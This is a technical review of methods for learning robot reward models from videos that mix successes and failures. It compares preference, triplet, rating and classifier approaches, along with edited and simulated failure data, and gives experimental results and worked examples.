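Even an encoder that places every frame correctly can give bad rewards if the goal embedding is wrong. Suppose that in the block-sweeping task, the embeddings 0, 2, 4 and 6 represent zero, one, two and three blocks in the zone, and that equal numbers of videos end in each state. Averaging the embeddings of the last frames then gives a goal of 3 instead of 6. In the table, $\kappa$ is set separately for each goal so that the starting state has a reward of -1.

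| Blocks in the zone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reward with $g = 6$ (successes only) | -1 | -0.44 | -0.11 | 0 |
| Reward with $g = 3$ (all videos) | -1 | -0.11 | -0.11 | -1 |

With the contaminated goal, the finished task gets the same reward as the untouched blocks. A policy trained on this reward would do best to sweep in one or two blocks and stop.

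A smaller share of failures can also change the ranking. If a share $p$ of the videos end at 0 and the rest at 6, then $g = 6(1-p)$. The state with two blocks in the zone, at 4, gets a higher reward than the finished state once $g$ drops below 5, which happens when more than one video in six fails. The finished state still scores above the untouched blocks until half the videos fail, so anyone who checked the reward only on complete successes and complete failures would miss the error.

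The remedy is to build the goal embedding only from frames known to show success, as Mattson and colleagues did. This requires either judging once per video whether it shows success or having a separate set of goal images, but it does not repair a damaged encoder.

The two kinds of damage also interact. If the encoder places every last frame at 6, their average is 6 however many videos fail, and the failures get full reward. If the encoder separates failures from successes, the failures pull the average away from the finished state. A better encoder therefore might not improve the reward unless the failed endings are also removed from the average.

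### Optimal transport and the order of frames

Optimal transport offers another way to get a reward from video, by comparing a new attempt with a demonstration frame by frame. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, describe the standard version. A pretrained encoder gives a cost $c_{ij}$ for matching frame $i$ of the attempt to frame $j$ of the demonstration, and similar frames cost less. Each video has $T$ frames, and each frame has a weight of $1/T$. The method finds the plan $p^*$ that matches all of this weight at the lowest total cost, where $p^*_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from frame $i$ to frame $j$. The reward for frame $i$ is

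$$r_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} c_{ij}\, p^*_{ij}$$

The order of the frames doesn't affect this calculation. Suppose the demonstration shows a cup on the table, on the table again and then on the shelf. In the attempt, the cup is on the table, then on the shelf, then back on the table because the robot knocked it off. Both videos contain two table frames and one shelf frame, so the plan can match each frame to an identical one, and the failed attempt gets a perfect score.

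Fu and colleagues' correction, TemporalOT, matches each frame only to demonstration frames within a fixed number of steps of it, and compares short runs of frames instead of single ones. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks with two demonstrations each, policies trained on this reward succeeded 61% of the time on average, against 36% for the best earlier optimal-transport method in the comparison. But the window has to be narrow to detect a short setback. In the cup example, even a window of one step either way allows a perfect match, because the second and third frames can swap places.

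A narrow window also assumes that the robot moves at about the demonstrator's speed. When Fu and colleagues made the demonstration four times faster, TemporalOT's success rate at putting a basketball through a hoop fell from 94% to 44%.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a case in which this assumption leads TemporalOT to give a higher reward to a slow attempt that never reaches the later steps than to one that completes the task. Dynamic time warping, an older method, forces matches to follow the order of the demonstration but allows any number of frames to match the same step. A robot can therefore wait at an intermediate step for most of the attempt and lose little or no reward.

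Their alternative, ORCA, scores how well the robot has covered the steps in order. Let $P_{t,j}$ be the estimated probability that frame $t$ of the attempt matches frame $j$ of the demonstration. The coverage of the first $j$ demonstration frames by time $t$ is

$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}$$

If the demonstration has $M$ frames, the reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,M-1}P_{t,M}$. The maximum in $C_{t,M-1}$ preserves credit for steps the robot has already covered, while the factor $P_{t,M}$ requires it to be in the final state now. If the robot knocks the cup off the shelf, both $P_{t,M}$ and the reward fall.

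Huey and colleagues tested the methods on ten simulated tasks, using demonstrations in which most of the action was five to ten times faster than normal. Policies trained with ORCA reached 0.50 of the expert's return on average, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT. When the demonstrations ran at normal speed, training first on TemporalOT's reward raised ORCA's result from 0.33 to 0.57.

These corrections to the matching still depend on the encoder. When Fu and colleagues trained a robot to put a brown block into a hole, it sometimes moved its arm to the hole and left the block behind. They suggest that the encoder had trouble distinguishing the block from a table of nearly the same colour. They also warn that a policy will inherit a demonstration's flaws, and with only one or two demonstrations, there are few or no successes to offset a failed one.

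## Preferences, triplets and ratings compared on mixed-quality demonstrations

Removing the failed videos would protect the encoder but could mean discarding most of a mixed-quality collection. The alternative is to keep the failures and collect some judgments of which attempts went better. Mattson and colleagues tested several ways of using such judgments on one simulated task by training policies on the resulting rewards.

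### Block sweeping with added noise

Mattson and colleagues used the X-MAGICAL task, in which a stick or a gripper pushes three blocks into a zone. The true reward at each step is the fraction of the blocks in the zone (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). For each of the four embodiments, they trained a policy on this reward and then made its actions increasingly random to produce attempts of every quality. They kept 600 videos per embodiment, 200 for training and 400 for testing, in equal groups by the number of blocks pushed in. If one of these groups is the attempts that pushed in no blocks, three videos in four are failures.

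The researchers trained the reward models on 600 videos of the gripper, the short stick and the long stick, and held out the medium stick. They then used each reward to train a medium-stick policy for 250,000 steps, with five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the policy 50 times and averaged its total true reward. Following Zakka and colleagues, they gave the policy the positions of the agent and the blocks as numbers. Only the reward depends on images, so a poor result can't be due to the policy's image processing.

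For comparison, they also trained one policy on the true reward and one on XIRL's reward, using an encoder trained only on videos of successes. They say this encoder was trained on 200 videos per embodiment, but they also describe a set of 877. If it was trained on the larger set, some of its advantage may come from more data rather than better data.

### Preferences between whole videos

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked videos. According to *SPLASH!* (2025), this was the first in-depth study of how a learner could use rankings to outperform very poor demonstrators. Earlier methods mostly looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were close to optimal. T-REX instead looks for one that gives higher-ranked attempts a higher total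 reward, so it can learn from failures by comparing them with better attempts.

The label here is a trajectory preference, which records which of two whole attempts is better. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each frame $s$, and the total for a video $v$ is $R(v) = \sum_{s \in v} \hat r(s)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two totals into the probability that $v_i$ is the better video:

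$$P(v_i \succ v_j) = \frac{e^{R(v_i)}}{e^{R(v_i)} + e^{R(v_j)}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\mu_1 \log P(v_i \succ v_j) + \mu_2 \log P(v_j \succ v_i)\big]$$

where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if $v_i$ is better and $(0, 1)$ if $v_j$ is. If the better video has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the totals the other way round, the loss is 1.31.

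The label doesn't show which part of the worse video went wrong. Each training step pushes up the reward of every frame in the better video and pushes down the reward of every frame in the worse one, with equal weight on every frame. These effects cancel for frames that look alike in both videos. In the cup example, reaching and grasping appear in both successes and failures, so over many pairs the reward should concentrate on frames that only the better attempts contain, such as the cup on the shelf. This objective doesn't require the two videos to end the same way, or progress to track elapsed time.

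Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, all from partly trained game-playing agents. Ranking 12 demonstrations yields only 66 preferences, so they cut the demonstrations into clips and gave each clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, the policy averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. But in Hero, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

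The choice of clips also lets elapsed time influence the reward again. Brown and colleagues never took the clip from the worse attempt at a later point than the clip from the better one, partly because this encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. With robots, this could reward a setback. If a robot drops the cup and then recovers, a clip of the cup lying on the table could count as better than a clip of a cup halfway up in an attempt that later failed.

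Mattson and colleagues' version, X-RLHF (cross-embodiment reinforcement learning from human feedback), applies the same loss to videos of different embodiments, and its formula adds up rewards over whole videos. They used 5,000 labels, about 3% of the 179,700 possible pairs among 600 videos. A program generated the labels by checking which attempt had the higher average true reward per step. They chose the average because the long stick does the task in fewer steps.

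The labels compare averages, but the formula compares totals. Suppose one attempt lasts 50 steps and averages 0.4, and another lasts 100 steps and averages 0.3. The shorter attempt is labelled as better, but the totals are 20 and 30, so a model that had learned the true reward exactly would get this pair wrong. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward at every step could fix the error, because the totals would become 5 and 0. The learned reward may therefore differ from the true one by a constant unrelated to the blocks.

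### A goal that cancels out

XIRL's reward is the negative squared distance to a goal embedding. Mattson and colleagues also tried to train that reward directly from preferences, in a method they call XPrefs. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with

$$\hat r(s) = -\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $g$ is the average embedding of a set of images known to show the finished task. This appears to combine two kinds of information, the preferences and the goal.

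Because $g$ depends on the encoder, it changes whenever the encoder does. When the researchers recomputed $g$ every 1,000 steps, the training loss spiked each time. They therefore computed $g$ once, before training, and kept it fixed, which let the training settle.

But a fixed $g$ no longer gives the encoder any information about the goal. If $g$ is $(5, 2)$, for example, the encoder can add $(5, 2)$ to every embedding, so that $\phi(s) = \phi'(s) + g$. The reward is then $-\|\phi'(s)\|^2$, which doesn't depend on $g$. This is X-RLHF with a reward that can't be positive. That restriction matters little, because subtracting the same constant from every frame's reward doesn't change the comparison between two videos of equal length.

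Policies trained on XPrefs did about as well as those trained on X-RLHF. Setting $g$ to zero, which removes the goal images from the method, also made no clear difference. Having a goal embedding in the formula is therefore not evidence that a reward model has learned what the finished task looks like.

### Triplets and distances between videos

One way out of this circle is to train the encoder first and compute the goal afterwards. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, had already trained an encoder from preferences in a method they call RAPL. A person ranks three videos from best to worst. The best is the anchor $a$, the next is the positive $p$ and the worst is the negative $n$. The encoder should place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative:

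$$P(a \succ p \succ n) = \frac{e^{-d(a,p)}}{e^{-d(a,p)} + e^{-d(a,n)}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two whole videos, and training maximises this probability over the ranked triplets. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), which develops RAPL further, describes the same label as a choice of which of two videos is more similar to the anchor.

XTriplets, the version by Mattson and colleagues, differs from RAPL in three ways. It trains on several embodiments together. It measures $d$ as a Euclidean distance, whereas RAPL uses optimal transport. After the encoder is trained, XTriplets uses XIRL's reward, which is the distance from a single frame to the goal, whereas RAPL matches the frames of a new attempt to those of a preferred video.

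The change of reward may matter a lot, because triplets constrain the distances between videos but not the distance from a frame to the goal. Suppose each frame's embedding is a single number, the goal is at 3, and $d$ is the sum of the squared frame-by-frame differences between two videos.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best video (anchor) | 0 | 1 | 3 | -13 |
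| Middle video (positive) | 0 | 1 | 2 | -14 |
| Worst video (negative) | 0 | 3 | 2 | -10 |

The anchor is at distance 1 from the positive and 5 from the negative, so the triplet has a probability of 0.98 and a loss near zero. Yet the worst video gets the highest total, and its second frame gets the highest possible reward. A preference label would reveal the error, because with these totals the Bradley-Terry model gives the best video only a 5% chance of being preferred to the worst.

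RAPL uses the same kind of distance to learn from triplets and to compute the reward, so its training objective is closer to the reward the policy later receives. Tian, Xu and colleagues trained it on 150 simulated triplets for a robot arm that had to push objects to a goal region together rather than one at a time. The resulting policies succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the result with the true reward. Direct preference learning with the same amount of data reached at most about 10%.

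### Ratings that decide which videos to align

XIRL-Buckets asks less of the person giving the labels, who only has to rate each video once. The ratings sort the videos into groups, or buckets, and temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) then aligns only videos from the same bucket. With $\mu_{ij}^t$ as the average frame number on the return trip from frame $t$ of video $i$ through video $j$, the loss is

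$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{b} \; \sum_{\substack{i,j \in b \\ i \ne j}} \; \sum_t \big(\mu_{ij}^t - t\big)^2$$

where $b$ runs over the buckets. An attempt that left two blocks behind is compared with others that did about as badly, so the loss never asks for its last frame to match the last frame of a success.

The loss also doesn't push those two frames apart. The encoder doesn't learn which buckets are better, or even that one bucket differs from another. XIRL-Buckets separates a failed ending from the goal only if the two look different and the encoder preserves that difference. The goal images later supply the information about what counts as success.

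Mattson and colleagues simulated the ratings by ordering the videos by true reward and cutting the list into 18 buckets of 32, which accounts for 576 of the 600 videos. They count this as roughly 600 ratings, against 5,000 preferences for X-RLHF. But their example of how a person might rate the videos is a five-point scale, which is much coarser than 18 grades. With only four block counts, most of the boundaries between buckets must separate attempts with the same number of blocks, perhaps by how early the blocks arrived. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works with five groups.

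### A classifier for finished states

The remaining method is simpler. A goal classifier learns to tell images of the finished task from other images, and its output probability $p(s)$ is the reward. If $G$ is the set of goal images and $D$ is the set of frames from the mixed-quality videos, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s \in G} \log p(s) - \sum_{s \in D} \log\big(1 - p(s)\big)$$

The classifier uses no ratings or preferences, and every frame in $D$ counts as a negative example. That includes the last frames of the successful videos, which show all three blocks in the zone. Labelling these frames as negative is an error that penalises success. If $D$ contains as many finished frames as $G$, and the classifier can't tell them apart, the best it can do is give them a probability of 0.5.

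The more serious problem may be that the labels don't record partial progress. A frame with two blocks in the zone gets the same negative label as one in which the agent hasn't moved. A classifier that fit these labels well would give almost no reward until the task was finished, so a policy would have little to learn from before then.

### The policies that learned and those that didn't

To test the reward models separately from any policy, Mattson and colleagues added up each model's predicted reward over each of the 400 medium-stick test videos and compared the order of these totals with the order of the true totals. Pairwise accuracy is the share of video pairs that a model puts in the right order.

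| Reward model | Information about quality | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policy trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL on successes | Successful videos only | 0.78 | 0.84 | Best; pushes in all three blocks quickly |
| XIRL on mixed videos | Goal images | 0.61 | 0.75 | Gets no block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | Goal images | 0.61 | 0.76 | Poor |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 preferences | 0.80 | 0.85 | Good, but behind XIRL on successes |
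| XTriplets | Up to 128,000 triplets, goal images | 0.44 | 0.67 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | About 600 ratings, goal images | 0.52 | 0.71 | Slightly below X-RLHF |

XIRL trained on successful demonstrations led to better policies than the true reward. The true reward stays at 0 until a block enters the zone, whereas XIRL's reward also rises as a block moves toward it, so a policy gets useful feedback earlier. None of the methods trained on mixed videos did as well.

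The comparison between XIRL on mixed videos and XIRL-Buckets is the most informative because the two methods differ so little. Both use TCC, the same mixed collection, the same network and a goal embedding computed from known goal images, but the loss compares different pairs of videos. The policy failed completely when pairs came from the whole collection, but learned much of the task when the paired videos were of similar quality. Because the goal images were known, a contaminated goal cannot explain the failure, which leaves the encoder as the cause. The success of XIRL-Buckets suggests that aligning good attempts with bad ones harmed the encoder.

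XTriplets did badly despite having far more labels than X-RLHF. It trained on 4,000 batches of 32 triplets, or 128,000 draws, though some triplets may have been repeated. Mattson and colleagues call the result surprising, given how well RAPL had worked, and suggest two explanations, the mixed-quality data and the Euclidean distance. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues gave direct preference learning only 150 labels, while X-RLHF had 5,000, and they noted that doubling the labels improved direct preference learning. Triplets may well be the better choice when labels are scarce. Tian and colleagues' RAPL rewards also had 10 expert demonstrations to match against, while XTriplets had none. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but neither shows which of these differences matters most.

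Transfer to a new embodiment doesn't seem to be the main problem for XTriplets either. Its Kendall's tau was 0.44 on the unseen medium stick but only 0.22 on the short stick, which was in its training data. X-RLHF stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 on all four embodiments.

### Good rankings from a bad reward

XIRL on mixed videos had a tau of 0.61 and taught the policy nothing useful. XIRL-Buckets had a tau of 0.52 and produced one of the better policies. Anyone choosing between the two by their rankings would have picked the wrong one. (Mattson and colleagues make the same point about XTriplets, but less convincingly, since they describe its policy in one place as similar to the goal classifier's and in another as far better.)

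They suggest that a model can rank most attempts correctly while misjudging a small but critical set of states. Suppose a failed attempt gets a reward of -1 for 95 frames and then, wrongly, 0 for the last five. Its total is -95. A successful attempt whose reward rises evenly from -1 to 0 over 100 frames has a total of about -50, so the ranking is right. But a policy trained on this reward can learn to reach whatever state the last five frames have in common. If it gets there after 20 frames and stays, its total is about -20, which is higher than the successful attempt's. The test videos came from noisy versions of good policies, which were not trained to exploit the model's mistakes.

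The ranking measures also leave out part of the data. Without ties, a pairwise accuracy of 0.84 would mean a tau of 0.68, not 0.78. The two figures are consistent if about 7% of the pairs are tied in true reward and the accuracy measure counts those ties as errors. Attempts that never get a block into the zone all have a true total of 0, and if they make up a quarter of the test videos, ties between them account for about 6% of pairs. In that case, neither measure tests how a model orders these attempts.

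Several models, including XIRL trained on successes, gave these attempts widely different total rewards, so the spread isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that has pushed a block most of the way has done better than one spinning in a corner, and a reward that reflects this can help a policy learn. For XIRL trained on mixed videos, though, Mattson and colleagues suspect that the spread comes from the model giving high rewards to poor attempts. We can't tell the two cases apart from the totals alone, which is a reason to look at the rewards over time.

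### Predicted curves on a failure and a success

Mattson and colleagues plotted every model's predicted reward over one failed and one successful attempt. On the failure, most of the curves stayed low and nearly flat, as they should when no block reaches the zone. The curve from XIRL trained on mixed videos spiked upward. XTriplets gave fairly high reward to states that did not advance the task, a kind of error that the triplet objective allows.

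On the successful attempt, the reward curve from XIRL trained on mixed videos looked surprisingly dense and informative. The reward from XIRL trained on successes also rose throughout, even while the agent was moving away from the zone to fetch more blocks. A simpler reward based on the agent's distance to the zone would have fallen then and discouraged the agent from fetching them.

The X-RLHF reward curve rose in steps, much like the true reward, jumping when a block entered the zone and giving little guidance in between. The policies trained on it learned to push as many blocks as possible into the zone in a single sweep, and the reward seemed to offer little after the second block. So although X-RLHF ranked the test videos more accurately than the other methods, its policies tended to neglect the third block.

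The labels may have contributed to this, although nobody has tested it. For example, suppose two attempts each last 100 steps. In the first, the agent pushes in two blocks by step 20 and then does nothing, so its average true reward is 0.53. In the second, it brings in the blocks one at a time, at steps 40, 60 and 80, and finishes the task with an average of 0.40. The label is higher for the first attempt, even though the agent never finishes. This is reasonable as a judgment of speed, but a person asked which attempt succeeded would choose the second. A label based on the final state would rank the second attempt higher, but would ignore how quickly the agent worked.

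Mattson and colleagues propose asking for more preferences while the policy is learning, so that the labels cover the policy's own behavior. They also suggest adding the X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets rewards together, because the shapes of their curves seem to complement each other.

The spike comes from a single failed attempt, so it is weak evidence that TCC pulled failed endings towards successful ones. The bucket comparison better supports the broader claim that the harm comes from aligning videos of unequal quality.

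### Computed labels and a single task

A program generated every preference, triplet and rating in this experiment from the true reward, without mistakes. Human labels would be noisier, and the noise may affect the three kinds of label by different amounts. A wrong preference affects one comparison in 5,000, while a failed demonstration placed in the top bucket affects every alignment in that bucket that uses it.

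The T-REX experiments give some idea of how well preferences tolerate labelling errors. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring attempts in the ranking for a simulated hopping robot, performance stayed fairly good until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare the Atari videos and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels agreed with the true scores 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, yet the policies still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. These results are encouraging for X-RLHF, but games have a score that most people would try to maximise, and it's harder to say how much better one clumsy attempt at folding a shirt is than another. There seems to be no comparable test for XIRL-Buckets.

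The transfer to a new body was also mild, because the medium stick's length is between those of the short and long sticks, which were both in the training data. Mattson and colleagues trained policies only for the medium stick, whereas Zakka and colleagues also held out the gripper. Mattson and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether preferences or ratings would carry over to a body unlike any in the videos.

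Finally, these experiments all used one flat, simulated world with three blocks, and all the failures came from adding noise to a good policy. *SPLASH!* describes an earlier method, D-REX, that also adds noise to a demonstrator and ranks the results by the amount of noise, so nobody has to label them. Adding noise is an easy way to get failures, but it produces only some kinds. A noisy sweeper misses blocks, wanders off or runs out of time. It is unlikely to sweep the blocks carefully into the wrong place, as a robot might after misreading an instruction, and a reward model trained only on noisy failures may not recognise that kind of failure.

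## Edited, simulated and real examples of failure

Besides adding noise to a policy, researchers get examples of failure by editing videos of successes, provoking failures in a simulator, and keeping recordings of mistakes that real robots make. These sources differ in the labels they provide and in the failures they leave out.

Learning from failed attempts is an older idea than large reward models. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treated a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do. According to IEEE Spectrum's *how robots can learn from your pathetic failures*, the robot watched a person fail at two tasks, propping up a block and throwing a ball into a basket, and then tried different motions until it succeeded. EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes* explains that the hole in the donut is the failed gesture and the dough is the range of alternatives to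 explore. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) similarly learned rewards from successful and failed demonstrations together. This early work gives each demonstration a single label, which doesn't show when the attempt went wrong.

### Successful videos played backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of demonstrations, which they assume are all successful. They create failures by cutting a video at a random frame and adding the preceding frames in reverse order. In their example, a video of a robot picking up a cup plays forwards until the grasp and then backwards, so the robot seems to have grasped the cup and then dropped it.

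The progress labels run backwards too. If the original video has $T$ frames and the reversal starts after frame $i$, the $k$-th reversed frame shows frame $i-k$ again and gets the label $(i-k)/T$. Here is a ten-frame video of a success, rewound after frame 7, next to the real drop from the earlier examples.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
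| Rewound success, label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Real drop, true progress | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that relied on elapsed time would get the last three frames of the rewound video wrong, so training on such videos discourages that shortcut. The method also needs no new recordings or annotators. It seems to have helped Chen and colleagues' shirt-folding model, which recognised three more of the 12 failures when trained with reversed clips.

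A rewound video of a grasp differs from a video of a real drop. In the rewound video, the gripper lowers the cup to the table and lets go, and progress falls only as fast as the robot gained it. In a real drop, the gripper stays in the air, the cup may land on its side or roll away, and progress falls by 0.5 in a single frame. Rewound videos also never show a broken cup or a toppled shelf, because every frame comes from a success.

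Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores the content of the demonstration. A reversed video of someone stirring soup still shows them stirring soup, but its progress labels would fall. Other reversed videos show impossible events, such as water flowing up into a jug. A model might learn to recognise reversed footage rather than lost progress, which wouldn't help it with real failures.

### Changed instructions and shortened videos

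Zhang and colleagues also have a language model write five to ten paraphrases of each task's instruction. Lee and colleagues instead pair a successful video with a different instruction, one that the robot didn't carry out. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new instruction might be to clean the pot, which makes the video a complete failure. If the new instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, the video earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper.

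GPT-5 mini, a VLM from OpenAI, describes each video and plans instructions for which the video would deserve grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A small language model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks that the grades fit. The same images get a 5 with one instruction and a 1 with another, so a reward model can't fit the labels by judging only how smoothly the robot moves.

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points, keep the original instruction, and grade what the last frame shows. If a video of a robot placing a toy on a towel stops just before the gripper lets go, the last frame may show the toy in the air. The attempt with the toy monkey ended this way, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5 and described a placement that the video didn't show. Training on clipped videos could teach a model to avoid this error, but the effect may be weak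 because the grading instructions can treat failing to release an object as a minor fault, which lowers the score by only one grade.

Changing a video's instruction creates examples of the wrong object or the wrong task, and clipping a video creates examples of attempts that never start or that stop partway. Neither creates examples of setbacks, because the robot in these videos never misses a grasp or loses an object. The label is also a single grade for the final state, so it can't show when an attempt went wrong.

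### Testing on edited failures

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. It combines real attempts from RoboArena with demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, some of them edited. One person checked each example and accepted or rejected the proposed grade. The checkers also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for the grade, which may have influenced them.

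The benchmark scores models by mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and the correct grade. Lee and colleagues' own eight-billion-parameter model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, though it may have had an advantage because it helped produce the labels. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came 11th with 0.906, despite its training in robotics. These averages don't show how many errors were false positives, because giving a 3 to a complete failure counts the same as giving a 3 to a complete success.

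Lee and colleagues also trained a smaller, four-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. The table compares the results with Qwen3-VL, the VLM they started from.

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unedited demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With changed instructions added | 1.075 | 0.813 |
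| With changed instructions and clips added | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on unedited demonstrations, which all had the top grade, increased the model's overall error. This would be expected if the model had learned to give high grades to any video that resembled them. Adding the edited failures brought the overall error well below its level before training.

The edited examples made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow, since they all come from one robot platform. That is plausible, but RoboArena is only one of 23 equally weighted subsets in the overall error, and the failures in the other 22 come from the same editing process as the training data. The lower overall error therefore shows that the model learned to recognise edited failures on many robots, but it isn't evidence that the model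 got better at recognising real ones. Training on edited failures alone and testing on RoboArena would show how far editing can replace real failures.

### Failures sorted into groups

Videos of failed robot attempts often have no label beyond "failure". *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts these videos into groups to get more information from them. Its model turns a video and an instruction into lists of numbers, $v$ and $t$, and uses their similarity as the reward.

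The obvious way to train the reward model is to raise this similarity for successes and lower it for failures. Yang and colleagues warn that, with few robot videos, a model trained this way may become overconfident and score unfamiliar attempts inaccurately. One that they trained gave high rewards to failed attempts at a new task.

Their alternative clusters the failed videos of each task into three groups by the similarity of their features, and repeats this after every pass through the data. Each group has its own failure prompt, a short list of learned numbers that the model adds to the instruction. The instruction "close the drawer" then has three failure versions, $t^f_1$, $t^f_2$ and $t^f_3$, besides the normal one. For a failed video in group $k^*$, training raises

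$$\frac{e^{v \cdot t^f_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{v \cdot t/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{v \cdot t^f_k/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between the options. The video should match the failure version for its own group better than it matches the normal instruction or the other two failure versions. A successful video should match the normal instruction better than any of the failure versions.

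Yang and colleagues tested the reward on four simulated tasks. The model had seen no robot videos of these tasks and, at most, human videos of them. The robot predicted the video each possible action would produce, then chose the action whose video had the highest reward. It succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. That method had trained only on successes, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether grouping the failures matters. Better evidence for the grouping comes from a separate comparison, in which the failure prompts worked better than simple success and failure labels.

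However, the clusters may not correspond to causes of failure, since videos may be grouped because the drawer is in a similar place rather than because the robot made the same mistake. The method also evaluates whole clips, so it doesn't label the moment of failure. Yang and colleagues collected failures from random exploration and from attempts that nearly succeeded, and found that a mixture worked better than either source alone. This suggests that variety matters, but all their robot videos were simulated.

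### Failures staged in a simulator

A simulator records where every object is, so it can produce a failure and label when it happened. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then interferes with particular phases to produce six types of attempt.

| Type | How the researchers produce it | Reward label |
|---|---|---|
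| Success | Leave the plan unchanged | Rises throughout |
| Collision | Plan the path without collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then decays |
| Miss | Shift the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays |
| Fall | Rotate the gripper at random while it carries the object | Rises until the drop, then decays |
| Jitter | Add small random joint movements at every step | Scaled down, although the robot finishes |
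| Recover | Let the robot collide, then plan a new path | Falls at the collision, then rises again |

Interference doesn't always produce the intended failure. For instance, a shifted gripper may still catch the object, and the video would then show a success labeled as a failure. Automatic checks therefore discard any "miss" in which the object moved noticeably and any "fall" in which the robot wasn't holding the object securely beforehand.

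These are physical failures with a label for every frame, which edited successes can't provide. The labels still depend partly on design choices. After a missed grasp, the object is where it was before, so the decay in the label is a penalty rather than a loss of progress. After a drop, progress may fall at once, in which case a slowly decaying label would give too much credit to the frames just after it.

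Fang and colleagues combined 12,481 simulated attempts of this kind with videos from three other collections, for a total of 26,579. Their model's mean absolute error was 0.0809 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.1312 when they removed the failures from the training data.

This supports the use of failures, but the comparison also changes the amount of data. By the dataset's labels, at least 14,816 of the attempts are failures, so removing them removes more than half of the data. Replacing them with an equal number of successes would separate the two effects. Even the version without failures had a lower error than the seven other models in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.230, so much of the advantage over those models seems to come from learning this particular way of labelling progress.

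It's also unclear how well the training carries over to real robots. The full model's error was between 0.044 and 0.081 on the three simulated collections but 0.259 on DROID, the one real collection, even though its training data included DROID failures. The six types also leave out many failures, such as misread instructions and spills, because the simulated robot always goes for the right object and handles only solid objects.

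### Prompting with real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that edited successes can't faithfully represent the most common failures in real use, in which a robot reacts to the results of its own mistakes. For example, a robot that nudges a cup while reaching for it must then reach for it in an unfamiliar position, and its next action may make things worse. To test whether real failures help, the researchers added some to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining. The VLM was again GPT-5, and the attempts came from RoboArena.

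They tried three kinds of prompt, each with more information than the last:

- **Descriptions.** A language model condensed the evaluators' written comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
- **Descriptions and videos.** Images from a real attempt accompanied each description and showed the failure.
- **Descriptions, videos and rewards.** The prompt also gave a reward for every frame of the failed attempt, to show how far the score should fall and when.

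RoboArena has no frame-by-frame scores, so Tian and colleagues had GVL generate the rewards for the third prompt. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of rewards whose totals put the pair in the same order as the human evaluator. This is a weak filter, because a model that guessed at random would get the order right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. A correct total also doesn't guarantee that the reward falls at the right frame.

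The descriptions alone barely changed how often GVL ranked two attempts as people did. Adding videos improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious. Videos were not enough for pouring and tool use, where a robot may seem to make progress while doing the job badly, but adding the rewards improved accuracy on these tasks by about 10%. In one tool-use video, the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's prediction fell sharply at that point only when the prompt included rewards.

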